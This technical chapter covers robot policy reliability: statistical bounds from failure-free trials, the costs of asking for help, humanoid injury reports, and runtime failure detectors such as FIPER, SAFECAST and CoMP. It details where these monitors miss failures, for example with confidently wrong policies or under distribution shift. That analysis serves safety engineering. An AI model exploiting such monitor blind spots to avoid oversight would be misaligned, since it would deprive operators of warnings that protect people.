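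To detect such an interaction, the engineer needs four conditions: neither change, each one alone, and both. With success rates $s_0$, $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_{AB}$, the interaction is

$$I = s_{AB} - s_A - s_B + s_0$$

The interaction between two shifts is zero if their separate drops in success rate add up, and negative if the combination causes a larger drop than that sum. Estimating the interaction as precisely as a single drop takes about twice as many trials per condition, because it depends on four uncertain rates instead of two.

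Nobody can test every combination on hardware. Taking one change from each of STAR-Gen's 22 axes gives 231 pairs and 1,540 groups of three. At 20 trials each and a minute per trial, the pairs would take 77 hours and the groups of three more than 500. Even then, 20 trials would leave wide confidence intervals. Engineers can use a simulator to search for damaging combinations and then test the worst ones on the robot. They can also prioritize changes that tend to occur together, such as evening light and a lamp's glare on the cup.

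## Why irreversible failures demand more evidence

Twenty trials can show that a new lamp ruins the cup robot's performance, but they provide almost no information about a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks. The owner can accept not knowing how often such a failure happens if it only puts a cup on the wrong shelf. But if it could spill hot tea on a child, once in a thousand tasks may be far too often, and somebody has to establish the rate before the robot starts work.

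### Retries and first attempts

Suppose the cup robot succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts, and a failed attempt leaves the cup standing on the table. If the attempts are independent, a second try raises the success rate to 99 per cent and a third to 99.9 per cent. Many robot tasks allow such retries. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measured how much time is lost when a robot practises without a person resetting the scene. Most failed placements ended early, with a cube lying beside the tray, and only the few that ran until the time limit wasted much time. One failure didn't predict another, although the experiment had only five sessions. Retries help less when the cause of failure persists, as when an unfamiliar lamp stays on.

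Now suppose that one in ten failed attempts breaks the cup. A single attempt then has a 90 per cent chance of success, a 9 per cent chance of a harmless miss and a 1 per cent chance of breakage. If the robot keeps trying until the cup is either on the shelf or broken, it succeeds 98.9 per cent of the time and breaks the cup 1.1 per cent of the time. Retrying eliminates the harmless failures but makes breakage slightly more common, because every extra attempt is another chance to break the cup.

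A success rate that counts retries can also hide poor first attempts. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes 90 per cent success with retries from 90 per cent on the first attempt. A policy that succeeds on only 54 per cent of tries reaches 90 per cent if it is allowed up to three independent tries. And if the scoring rule checks only whether a cup is on the shelf at the end, a run in which the robot smashes one cup and then shelves another counts as a success.

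One remedy is to count harmful events separately. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for deciding whether a policy is ready for use, requires a grasp success rate of at least 92 per cent, drops in at most 3 per cent of runs and no collisions. It also limits missed grasps and duration. The policy has to meet all five conditions, so a high success rate can't compensate for a collision. However, zero collisions means little unless the number of runs is also known.

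### Many tasks in a row

A failure rate that looks small for one task can be large over a working life. If a robot succeeds with probability $s$ at each of $n$ independent tasks, the chance that it never fails is $s^n$. For 99 per cent success and 100 tasks, this is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so the robot has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through all 100 tasks, it may fail only about once in 10,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, accordingly judge a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, not by their average.

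Even one failure in 10,000 tasks may be too many. A household robot that does twenty tasks a day does 7,300 a year, which gives it a 52 per cent chance of failing at least once. A thousand such robots would have about 730 failures a year. Nobody will care if these are dropped socks, but if they are burns, the manufacturer will probably have to withdraw the product.

The formula $s^n$ assumes that failures are independent, but they often cluster. Suppose a policy always fails in one home in a hundred, because of something about the kitchen, and never fails in the others. The average success rate is 99 per cent, but over 100 tasks each, 99 homes have no failures and one has 100. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes the average a poor guide for any particular household. The household where the policy fails may notice the problem early, if the first failure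 is reversible.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. A rate that would produce this record less than 5 per cent of the time is hard to believe, so the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ for which the chance is exactly 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

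The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At a minute per trial, 30,000 trials take 500 hours of robot time, plus the time to reset the scene. Accepting lower confidence reduces the number of trials only moderately. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates simulated control policies, gives a figure of about 45 failure-free episodes to show a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent confidence, the figure would be 59.

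Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials if the robot never fails, 47,000 if it fails once and 63,000 if it fails twice. A robot therefore has to be considerably more reliable than the claim to have a good chance of passing the shortest test. One with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 74 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, compared with 5 per cent for one with a rate of exactly one in 10,000. But a team that starts again after every failure and reports only the clean run could eventually pass the less reliable robot, with about an even chance of doing so within fourteen attempts. Retraining the policy raises a related problem, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

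Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how many test miles it would take to show that autonomous vehicles are reliable. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Because injuries are far more common, a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety from fatal crashes, and that doing so becomes harder as the cars improve.

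### Clean trials under other conditions

The bound of $3/n$ applies only to conditions like those of the trials. If the cup robot completes 30,000 trials without failure, all with lukewarm tea in daylight, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below one in 10,000. Suppose that in use, one task in a hundred takes place under an untested lamp, where the robot fails 10 per cent of the time. Its overall failure rate is then about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the bound, and almost all the failures happen under the lamp.

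Drawing the trials at random from actual use would avoid this error. About 300 of the 30,000 would then take place under the lamp, and roughly thirty of those would fail, revealing the problem. But each failure would injure someone irreversibly, so engineers have to use stand-ins such as cold water and a dummy hand. These are safer but may differ from hot tea and a moving child in ways that matter.

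Counting trials may also overstate the evidence they provide. Gao, Gautam and colleagues note that robot trials can be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous period of operation, and that a run of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial. If a kitchen's layout determines whether the robot fails, 30,000 runs in one kitchen are closer to one independent trial than to 30,000.

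An engineer can sometimes divide the claim into parts that are easier to test. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous mistake in at most 1 per cent of tasks, and a separate safeguard misses at most 1 per cent of those mistakes. Then at most one task in 10,000 ends in harm. Each part needs about 300 trials without a failure, though the combined confidence is somewhat lower than for one test. The safeguard's 300 trials must all involve dangerous mistakes, which the engineer has to provoke, since waiting for them to occur naturally would take 30,000 tasks. The provoked mistakes must also resemble real ones. If glare causes the policy's mistakes and also blinds the safeguard's camera, a test in good light will greatly overstate the protection.

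Engineers can also gather evidence by analysing the design. Gao, Gautam and colleagues describe System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers examine what happens if the robot omits each command, issues it at the wrong moment or continues it for too long. For the cup robot, they might find that "open the gripper" is dangerous whenever the position estimate is out of date, and require a fresh camera image before every release. This analysis can uncover a hazard that would never appear in 30,000 trials, but it does not provide a failure rate, and nobody can guarantee that it covers every hazard.

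### When to ask for help

A robot that can call a person doesn't need to be equally reliable in every situation. Let $p$ be the probability that it fails if it acts alone, $C$ the cost of that failure and $h$ the cost of help. If help always prevents the failure, acting alone has an expected cost of $pC$ and asking costs $h$. The robot should ask when

$$pC > h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{h}{C}$$

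This is an old idea in statistics. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the cost-based version, in which a classifier may decline to answer at a fixed cost, to Chow's 1970 work. If help costs 5 dollars, the thresholds for three outcomes are as follows.

| Possible failure | Cost of the failure | Ask if the probability of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Broken cup | $10 | 0.5 |
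| Ruined carpet | $1,000 | 0.005 |
| Serious injury | $1,000,000 | 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000 |

A robot with a 40 per cent chance of breaking the cup should therefore go ahead, while one with a 0.1 per cent chance of seriously injuring somebody should ask first. This conclusion hardly depends on the exact dollar value placed on an injury, though people will disagree about that value and some will object to setting one at all. For any value between 100,000 and 10 million dollars, the threshold for asking lies between a one in 20,000 and a one in 2 million chance of injury. A few hundred trials could not show that the risk is that low.

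Estimating $p$ is the difficult part. To show that the risk in some kind of situation is below one in 200,000, an engineer would need about 600,000 trials of it without a failure. Without such evidence, the robot must ask every time under the rule, which costs 100 dollars a day for twenty tasks. Changing the task may be cheaper. Putting a lid on the cup or serving cooler tea lowers the cost of a spill, so the robot needs less evidence before it can work alone.

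Helpers make mistakes too. If the failure still occurs with probability $r$ after the robot has asked, asking costs $h + rC$ and the threshold becomes

$$p > r + \frac{h}{C}$$

If the helper fails once in 10,000 times, the threshold for the million-dollar injury rises from 0.000005 to 0.000105. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the person is more reliable than the robot, and very little on the price of help.

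*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works out a version of this rule for a simulated robot that has already failed and must diagnose the cause. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, unhelpfully 15 per cent and wrongly 5 per cent. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask if its diagnosis is right less than about 59 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent accuracy, asking costs 5.4 units on average and acting costs 7.0, while at 80 per cent, asking costs 4.8 and acting costs 3.0. If a question costs 10 units instead of 3, the robot should never ask.

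These figures assume that somebody can undo a wrong repair. If the penalty for a wrong repair is 1,000 units instead of 10, the threshold for acting without asking rises to about 94 per cent accuracy. It stays close to that however high the penalty goes, because the person the robot asks is sometimes wrong too. At this accuracy, the chance of a wrong repair is about 6 per cent whether the robot asks or not. When the harm is irreversible, neither option may be acceptable, and the robot needs a third one, such as leaving the object alone until somebody has inspected it.

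The robot also cannot rely on its own stated confidence. Pathak and Krishna tested six openly available vision-language models on the simulated failures. The models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether their diagnoses were correct, and they asked questions at about the same rate when the cost of a question changed fourfold. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and explicit costs instead.

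### The cost of doing nothing

Such strict thresholds can also cause losses by leaving a robot idle or a patient without treatment. The formula can include these losses. If waiting for help causes an expected loss $w$, the robot should ask only when $pC > h + w$. For the cup robot, $w$ is the nuisance of putting a cup away by hand, which is too small to matter much. In an emergency, $w$ can be large enough that the robot should act without asking.

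The evidence required depends on the best available alternative as well as on the severity of the harm. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of dying without an operation, no surgeon can arrive in time, and a surgical robot has completed 50 comparable operations without a death. The upper bound on the robot's death rate is 5.8 per cent, so operating is the safer choice even with this modest record. If a surgeon with a death rate of 1 per cent is available, the same record is far too short. The robot would need about 300 operations without a death to show that it is no worse than the surgeon.

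When Kalra and Paddock wrote about autonomous cars, crashes killed roughly 32,000 people a year in the United States, and human error caused more than 90 per cent of crashes. If autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, more people will die for each year spent collecting failure-free miles. But the missing evidence is needed to show whether they are safer, and Kalra and Paddock warn that the cars could do worse than people in some conditions or introduce new risks. They recommend new test methods, and rules designed from the start to change as evidence accumulates.

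How much evidence to require also depends on who bears the risk. A patient with no better option can agree to surgery by a robot with a short track record. But a passer-by near a humanoid robot hasn't agreed to the risk and gains little if the robot works well, so the cost of keeping the robot idle is a weak reason to expose them to that risk.

### Reported injuries and their causes

The incident record so far consists largely of videos, news reports and one lawsuit. These rarely establish what controlled the robot, so even if learned policies often caused serious harm outside their training data, the record might not show it.

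The clearest injury involves the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Futurism described footage, circulated in early 2026, of a G1 that lost its balance in front of a crowd in China, thrashed on the ground and hit a man in the nose. The man, apparently its operator, had tried to stop it from falling. Eren Chen, who claims to work for another robotics company, blamed reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error with rewards. He said Unitree had trained the robot to do whatever it took to stand up again.

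This is an outsider's interpretation of a video. Even if it is right, the cause may not be distribution shift. A policy trained only with nobody in reach would be in an unfamiliar situation once a person grabbed the robot. But if the training reward ignored the force of the limbs, the same thrashing could occur in a familiar situation. Distinguishing between these causes would require the robot's logs and details of its training.

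In other cases, a person was in control. The robot that kicked a child in June 2026 was reportedly under remote operation. Futurism also mentions a G1 that kicked a man in the groin while imitating his movements. In Macau in March 2026, a woman needed hospital treatment after a humanoid startled her from behind. According to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*, a man was operating the robot, and police reported no physical contact or injury. The same article notes that most impressive humanoid displays are pre-programmed or remotely operated, so a video of a robot hurting somebody isn't by itself evidence about a learned policy.

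Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, reports his warning that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to the newsletter The Rundown, he also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the claims and says that it fired him for poor performance. If true, the allegations would show that the robot could do severe damage, but not why it malfunctioned. The cause could have been a learned policy, a programming error or a faulty motor controller.

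None of these reports shows that distribution shift in a learned policy caused an injury. That is weak evidence of safety, because few autonomous robots work near the public and nobody has published how many hours they have worked there. For cars, the mileage is at least known. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015 and had been in 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock report that even this was too little driving to compare the fleet's injury rate with that of human drivers. For humanoids, the public record lacks both the number of hours worked and reliable information about causes.

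Some developers exclude dangerous uses outright. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a vision-language model that helps robots understand a scene and judge whether a task has succeeded. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind instructs users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare, transportation and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, personal injury or property damage. The instruction gives no failure rate, so it isn't evidence that the models would fail in a hospital, but anyone using them there would do so without the developer's support. Read literally, the mention of property damage could also rule out minor tasks, such as carrying someone else's cups.

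## Detecting trouble while the robot is running

Engineers can't test the cup robot in every kitchen before it starts work, but they can monitor each run. A runtime detector is a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when the current run seems likely to fail. A person or an automatic system must then respond, for example by taking over the controls or stopping the arm. In the previous section's calculation, a safeguard that missed at most 1 per cent of dangerous mistakes made harm a hundred times rarer. In most tests, current detectors miss far more than 1 per cent of failures, and some of their alarms come only after the failure has begun.

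### From observation to alarm

Most detectors repeat the same steps whenever the policy plans new actions:

1. The detector takes in the latest observation, the planned actions or both.
2. It computes a score, a number that should be higher in runs that are going to fail.
3. It compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score exceeds the threshold, it raises an alarm.

An alarm in a run that would have succeeded is a false alarm, and a failed run with no alarm in time is a missed failure. Lowering the score threshold for an alarm reduces missed failures but adds false alarms. If failing runs score no higher than successful ones, no threshold can separate them.

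### What the scores measure

Many scores measure how unfamiliar the current observation is. A program can group the image features from successful runs into clusters, then measure the distance from the current observation's features to the nearest cluster. Another method, random network distillation, uses two networks, the first of which has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. Engineers train the second to reproduce these lists for observations from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match for similar observations but usually differ more for unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them can serve as the score.

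Other scores measure disagreement between proposed actions. If several separately trained policies propose different movements, the training data probably don't determine the right one. Training several large policies takes a lot of compute, so some detectors instead draw many action chunks from a single diffusion or flow-matching policy. But these samples can also differ because more than one movement would work. In one scene, for example, 16 of 32 sampled chunks lead to a cup's handle and 16 to its rim, 8 cm away, and both grasps work. In another, the 32 chunks end at eight evenly spaced points along the same 8 cm, most of which offer nothing to grip. The standard deviation of the endpoints is 4 cm in the first scene and 2.6 cm in the second, so a detector that used it would wrongly rank the harmless scene as more worrying.

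Entropy ranks them correctly. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls in cell $c$ of a grid, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

This gives 1 bit for two equally common grasps and 3 bits for eight equally common end points.

A third approach compares successive plans. A policy may predict 16 actions, execute eight and then predict 16 more, so the end of the old plan and the start of the new one cover the same moments. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses a score called STAC, which rises when these overlapping predictions differ and is meant to catch erratic behaviour. Because a policy can also fail by steadily doing something useless, the full detector, Sentinel, also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. Finally, engineers can train a classifier on recordings of successful and failed runs.

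Each kind of score has its own blind spots, as the cup example shows.

| Score | A failure it can miss | A harmless event that can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observation | The handle is wet but looks normal | The table has a new cloth |
| Disagreement among actions | All samples lead to the coaster instead of the cup | The data leave open which of many good paths to take |
| Change between successive plans | The arm keeps reaching for the cup's old place | The policy settles on one of two good grasps |
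| Classifier trained on failures | The robot fails in a way that the recordings don't include | A successful run resembles a recorded failure |
| Vision-language model | A loose grip looks firm | The arm takes an unusual but workable route |

The most dangerous case is a confidently wrong policy, whose sampled actions agree and whose plans stay consistent while the arm moves to the wrong place. This can happen when a policy reaches for where an object used to be, or replays a demonstrated movement even though its camera shows a cat, as in the earlier experiments. A score based only on the actions could easily miss these failures, though one based on the image should detect the cat.

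Vision-language models can recognise some failures that action scores miss, but they also make mistakes. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia Pinel and colleagues (2026) trained one specifically to detect failures, and they show an example in which it judged a failed grasp successful. Römer and colleagues point out that such models are slow and can raise an alarm only once an error is visible.

Harmless novelty causes the opposite problem, false alarms. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) is designed to reduce them by checking only relationships that matter to the task, such as the gripper's position relative to an object. A new tablecloth doesn't affect these relationships. A vision-language model labels them in advance, so the robot doesn't have to run it during the task. RAFAIL needs no recorded failures and reached 73.4 per cent balanced accuracy on three physical tasks. Balanced accuracy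 is the average of the share of failed runs that the detector flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. A detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 50 per cent.

### How to set the threshold

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from successful runs alone. Suppose an engineer records $n$ of them, called calibration runs, and notes the highest score in each. The method assumes that a new successful run comes from the same conditions, so that its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ scores. If there are no ties, the chance that it exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration score is

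$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1}$$

To keep this chance at or below a chosen level $a$, the engineer needs $k \ge (n+1)(1-a)$. The threshold is therefore the calibration score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With 20 successful runs and $a = 0.1$, the formula gives $21 \times 0.9 = 18.9$, which rounds up to 19, so the threshold is the 19th value, the second-highest score. The chance of a false alarm in a new successful run is then 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. Using the highest score instead would reduce it to 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. For any level below 1/21, the formula gives the 21st value, but there are only 20. Only an infinite threshold could then guarantee the level, and the detector would never raise an alarm. A finite threshold requires at least 99 successful runs for a level of 1 per cent, and 999 for 0.1 per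 cent.

The 9.5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 20 runs that the engineer might have recorded. If a set happens to contain only low scores, the threshold will be too low. When the threshold is the 19th of 20 values, there is about a 7 per cent chance that the detector's true false-alarm rate exceeds 20 per cent. More calibration runs reduce that chance.

### Missed failures and changed conditions

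The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the recognition of successful runs, and that a similar guarantee for failures would require failure data. Those data are hard to collect when a failure could injure somebody, and a detector calibrated on harmless substitutes may respond differently to real failures.

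Distribution shift undermines the guarantee as well. Suppose the engineer calibrates the cup robot's detector in daylight, where successful runs score between 2 and 5, and sets the threshold at 4.8. If the new lamp raises every score by 3 in the evening, every successful run scores at least 5 and sets off an alarm. The 10 per cent bound still holds in daylight, but it does not apply to evenings. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the unfamiliar situations the engineer wanted the detector for.

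### FIPER's two warnings

FIPER, a detector from Römer and colleagues, reduces false alarms by requiring two warning signs at once. It uses random network distillation to score how unfamiliar the policy's image features are, and entropy to score how widely the policy's sampled action chunks vary. It sums each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps, so one odd image has little effect, and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. A new tablecloth may raise the first score, but the robot continues if the sampled actions still point clearly to one or two grasps.

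The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks, using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each physical task for training and calibration. To provoke failures, they changed the size or position of objects, or twisted the rope. The alarm time is the average point at which FIPER flagged a failing run, expressed as a share of the maximum run length.

| Task | Test runs | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
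|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort two blocks, simulated | 400 | 75% | 43% | 66% | 32% |
| Stack blocks, simulated | 800 | 84% | 38% | 73% | 28% |
| Push a T-shaped object, simulated | 300 | 98% | 56% | 71% | 32% |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel, physical | 20 | 100% | 30% | 85% | 33% |
| Push a chair under a table, physical | 20 | 100% | 7% | 96% | 27% |

FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 78 per cent. The four baselines ranged from 61 per cent, for distance to the nearest cluster, to 69 per cent, for logpZO, which estimates how likely the observation is among those from successful runs. STAC reached 68 per cent overall but detected only 9 per cent of the failures in block sorting. Römer and colleagues explain that STAC's score also rises when a policy commits to one of several good options, which happens often in such tasks. On average, FIPER raised the alarm 30 per cent of the way through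 the maximum run length, compared with 35 per cent for logpZO and 42 per cent for STAC.

The perfect detection rates on the physical tasks are based on few failures. The pretzel test had only ten, and detecting all ten is compatible with a true detection rate of 72 per cent. The researchers also chose each method's window length and type of threshold based on its results across these same tasks, so all the methods may do somewhat worse on a new task.

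The choice of threshold also matters a great deal. The results above use a separate threshold for each moment of the run, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. If each threshold has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, a run with ten independent moments has a 65 per cent chance of at least one. Successive scores are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but the guarantee still fails. A conformal band avoids this by calibrating on the largest deviation in each run, and a constant conformal threshold does so by calibrating on the highest score, as in the derivation above. The table shows averages across the five tasks.

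| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Separate limits, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores | Constant conformal | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score | Constant conformal | 93% | 57% | 20% |

With the two conformal thresholds and both scores, the false-alarm rates were 16 and 13 per cent, although the researchers had set levels between 1 and 10 per cent. This doesn't refute the theorem, because its guarantee doesn't cover the altered conditions used in about 70 per cent of the test runs. The physical tasks also had only ten calibration runs each, too few to support any level below 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. The researchers trained the novelty score on the calibration runs too, although the proof requires separate ones.

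Römer and colleagues prefer to raise an alarm only when both scores trigger it, but they suggest that letting either score trigger it may be better where a failure could endanger people. For the cup robot, using either score would lower the share of missed failures from 9 to 7 per cent but cause false alarms in more than half of the successful runs.

### Learning from failed runs

SAFE, which Gu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses recorded failures to train a small network that estimates, at every step, whether the run will eventually fail. The network bases its estimate on the VLA's hidden state, the intermediate numbers the VLA computes before it outputs an action. A conformal band then sets an alarm threshold that changes over the run. SAFE doesn't need to sample extra actions, so it adds little computation. However, both the network and the threshold depend on recordings that may not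 resemble later use.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) supplement these recordings with runs under deliberately altered conditions. They place distracting objects in the scene, reword the instruction or do both, then run the unchanged policy on the task again. They use the new runs for training the detector, calibrating it or both.

They tested SAFE and SAFECAST with π0 and OpenVLA, another VLA, in simulated LIBERO tasks, and with π0 and π0-FAST on a physical arm. The tests included unfamiliar objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. To measure performance, they used the F1 score

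$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of failures detected, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed failures. The table shows averages over nine conformal levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Setting | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Physical arm, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
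| Physical arm, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every setting, but on the physical arm with π0, raising an alarm in every run would have scored higher than either method. This is partly because the F1 score gives no credit for raising no alarm in a successful run. If a share $q$ of runs fails, constant alarms score $2q/(1+q)$, so their score of 0.73 implies that about 58 per cent of the runs failed. Constant alarms would be useless in practice because the robot would stop in every run, but their higher score shows that both detectors missed many failures on this robot, on average over the nine levels.

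The paper also reports a score it calls ROC-AUC, which was 0.26 for SAFE and 0.38 for SAFECAST on the same robot. Guessing normally scores 0.5 on ROC-AUC, but in this paper constant alarms score 0. The scores can therefore be used to rank the paper's own methods, but not to compare them with results published elsewhere. Neither measure depends on when the alarm came.

Adding altered runs helps only if the alterations resemble the changes the robot later meets. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts. It may still be a practical way to make a detector less sensitive to foreseeable changes. The researchers also found that training the detector on simulated runs and calibrating it on physical ones worked better than using their smaller set of physical runs alone. A hospital or factory could therefore record many of the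 failures in simulation, where they harm nobody.

### Uncertainty about the policy's weights

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CoMP, a method for estimating epistemic uncertainty without training several policies. CoMP starts from a trained flow-matching policy and estimates how much the weights in its last layer could vary while still fitting the training data. Each plausible set of weights would produce a slightly different action chunk, and the spread of these chunks is the uncertainty score.

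The calculation has to follow the policy through all the steps that turn noise into actions. An earlier method, BayesDiff, treats the weights at each step as if they were unrelated to those at the step before. A simple example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose there are $T$ steps, and a deviation in the weights shifts the action by $e/T$ at each one, where $e$ has variance $\sigma^2$. With the same weights throughout, the shifts add up to $e$, with variance $\sigma^2$. With fresh independent weights at every step, they partly cancel, and the variance is only

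$$T \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{T^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

Calculating the action in more steps would then make the policy appear more certain, although the training data haven't changed. On three simulated tasks, BayesDiff found only 6 to 23 per cent of the spread in a reference calculation with thousands of sampled weights. CoMP, which tracks the link between the weights and the evolving action, came within 0.2 per cent of the reference.

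An accurate estimate of this spread can still miss a failure, because the last layer receives only the information that earlier layers have kept. In another experiment, the researchers made the instructions for π0.5 progressively vaguer while keeping the images the same. The uncertainty scores hardly changed, because little information about the vagueness reached the last layer. When the researchers added the policy's own image and language features to the calculation, nearly all the scores rose as the wording became vaguer.

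In a test of CoMP's failure detection, π0.5 attempted nine tasks it hadn't trained on from LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. The tasks were chosen because π0.5 succeeded on them 30 to 70 per cent of the time, and the test used 20 calibration runs for each. The better of CoMP's two versions reached an accuracy of 0.794, and its alarms came on average 47.4 per cent of the way through the maximum run length. It beat five other methods that need only a single trained policy, including BayesDiff, on both measures. On a second set of simulated tasks, it only matched the best of these methods, and pairs of separately trained policies did better.

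CoMP's accuracy is almost the same as FIPER's 78 per cent, but they were tested on different tasks and policies, so this doesn't show that the two detectors are equally good. CoMP is slow. With π0.5, each decision took 1.85 seconds on a powerful graphics card, compared with 0.5 seconds for the fastest alternative tested. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues argue that the delay is justified where a missed failure does more harm than a slower decision. This works if the arm can wait for each result before it moves. If it keeps moving at ten commands a second, it carries out about 18 commands before the score is ready.

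### Failures and harmless changes

The detectors so far rely mostly on numbers from the policy and give little information about what has gone wrong. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) proposes FIDeL, a detector that works with any policy and shows where in the image the problem is.

FIDeL divides each image into patches. For each moment of the successful demonstrations, it stores the average features of every patch and how much they vary. During a run, it finds the stored moment that best matches the current image, allowing for content that has shifted between patches and for a robot that works faster or slower than in the demonstrations. It then marks the patches whose difference from that moment exceeds a conformal threshold. If it marks enough patches, it gives a vision-language model the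 current image, a matching image from a demonstration, a map of the unusual patches and a description of the task. The model classifies the change as harmless, such as somebody walking past in the background, or as a failure, such as a spilled cup.

The researchers recorded a person operating the robot in ten household and industrial tasks, and included both harmless changes and failures. They also tested FIDeL on a robot that used ACT to solder. Without the vision-language model, FIDeL's score ranked an unusual image above a normal one 70.5 per cent of the time on the ten tasks and 86.7 per cent of the time on soldering. For logpZO, the figures were 65.2 and 82.6 per cent. STAC needs a policy's planned actions, so it could be used only on soldering, where it did little better than chance, at 53.6 per cent.

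Recognising unusual images was easier than recognising failures. When Rolland and colleagues counted harmless changes as normal, the share of normal soldering images that FIDeL classified correctly fell by 23 percentage points. Adding the vision-language model recovered much of this loss. The complete system detected 85.8 per cent of failure images and classified 74.8 per cent of the others as normal. It outperformed Sentinel, which tended to miss failures, and FAIL-Detect, which uses logpZO and raised too many alarms.

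These percentages count single images, whereas FIPER's count whole runs. If the system wrongly flags a quarter of the normal images, a long run could easily contain a false alarm, so an engineer would have to require several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm. The vision-language model also classified some real failures as harmless. Because FIDeL can match each image to any moment of the demonstrations, it can miss steps done in the wrong order. If a robot has to press three buttons in a fixed sequence, every press may look normal even if the robot swaps the second and third.

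### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{alarm}} + t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{last}}$$

where $t_{\text{response}}$ is the time needed to take over or stop, and $t_{\text{last}}$ is the last moment at which doing so would still help. Suppose the cup robot has 20 seconds for its task, lifts a full cup after 8 seconds and opens the gripper at the shelf after 18. An alarm at 47.4 per cent, CoMP's average, comes after 9.5 seconds. That leaves time to keep the gripper closed, but the tea is already in the air. If the problem is that the arm lifts the cup too fast, the alarm comes too late.

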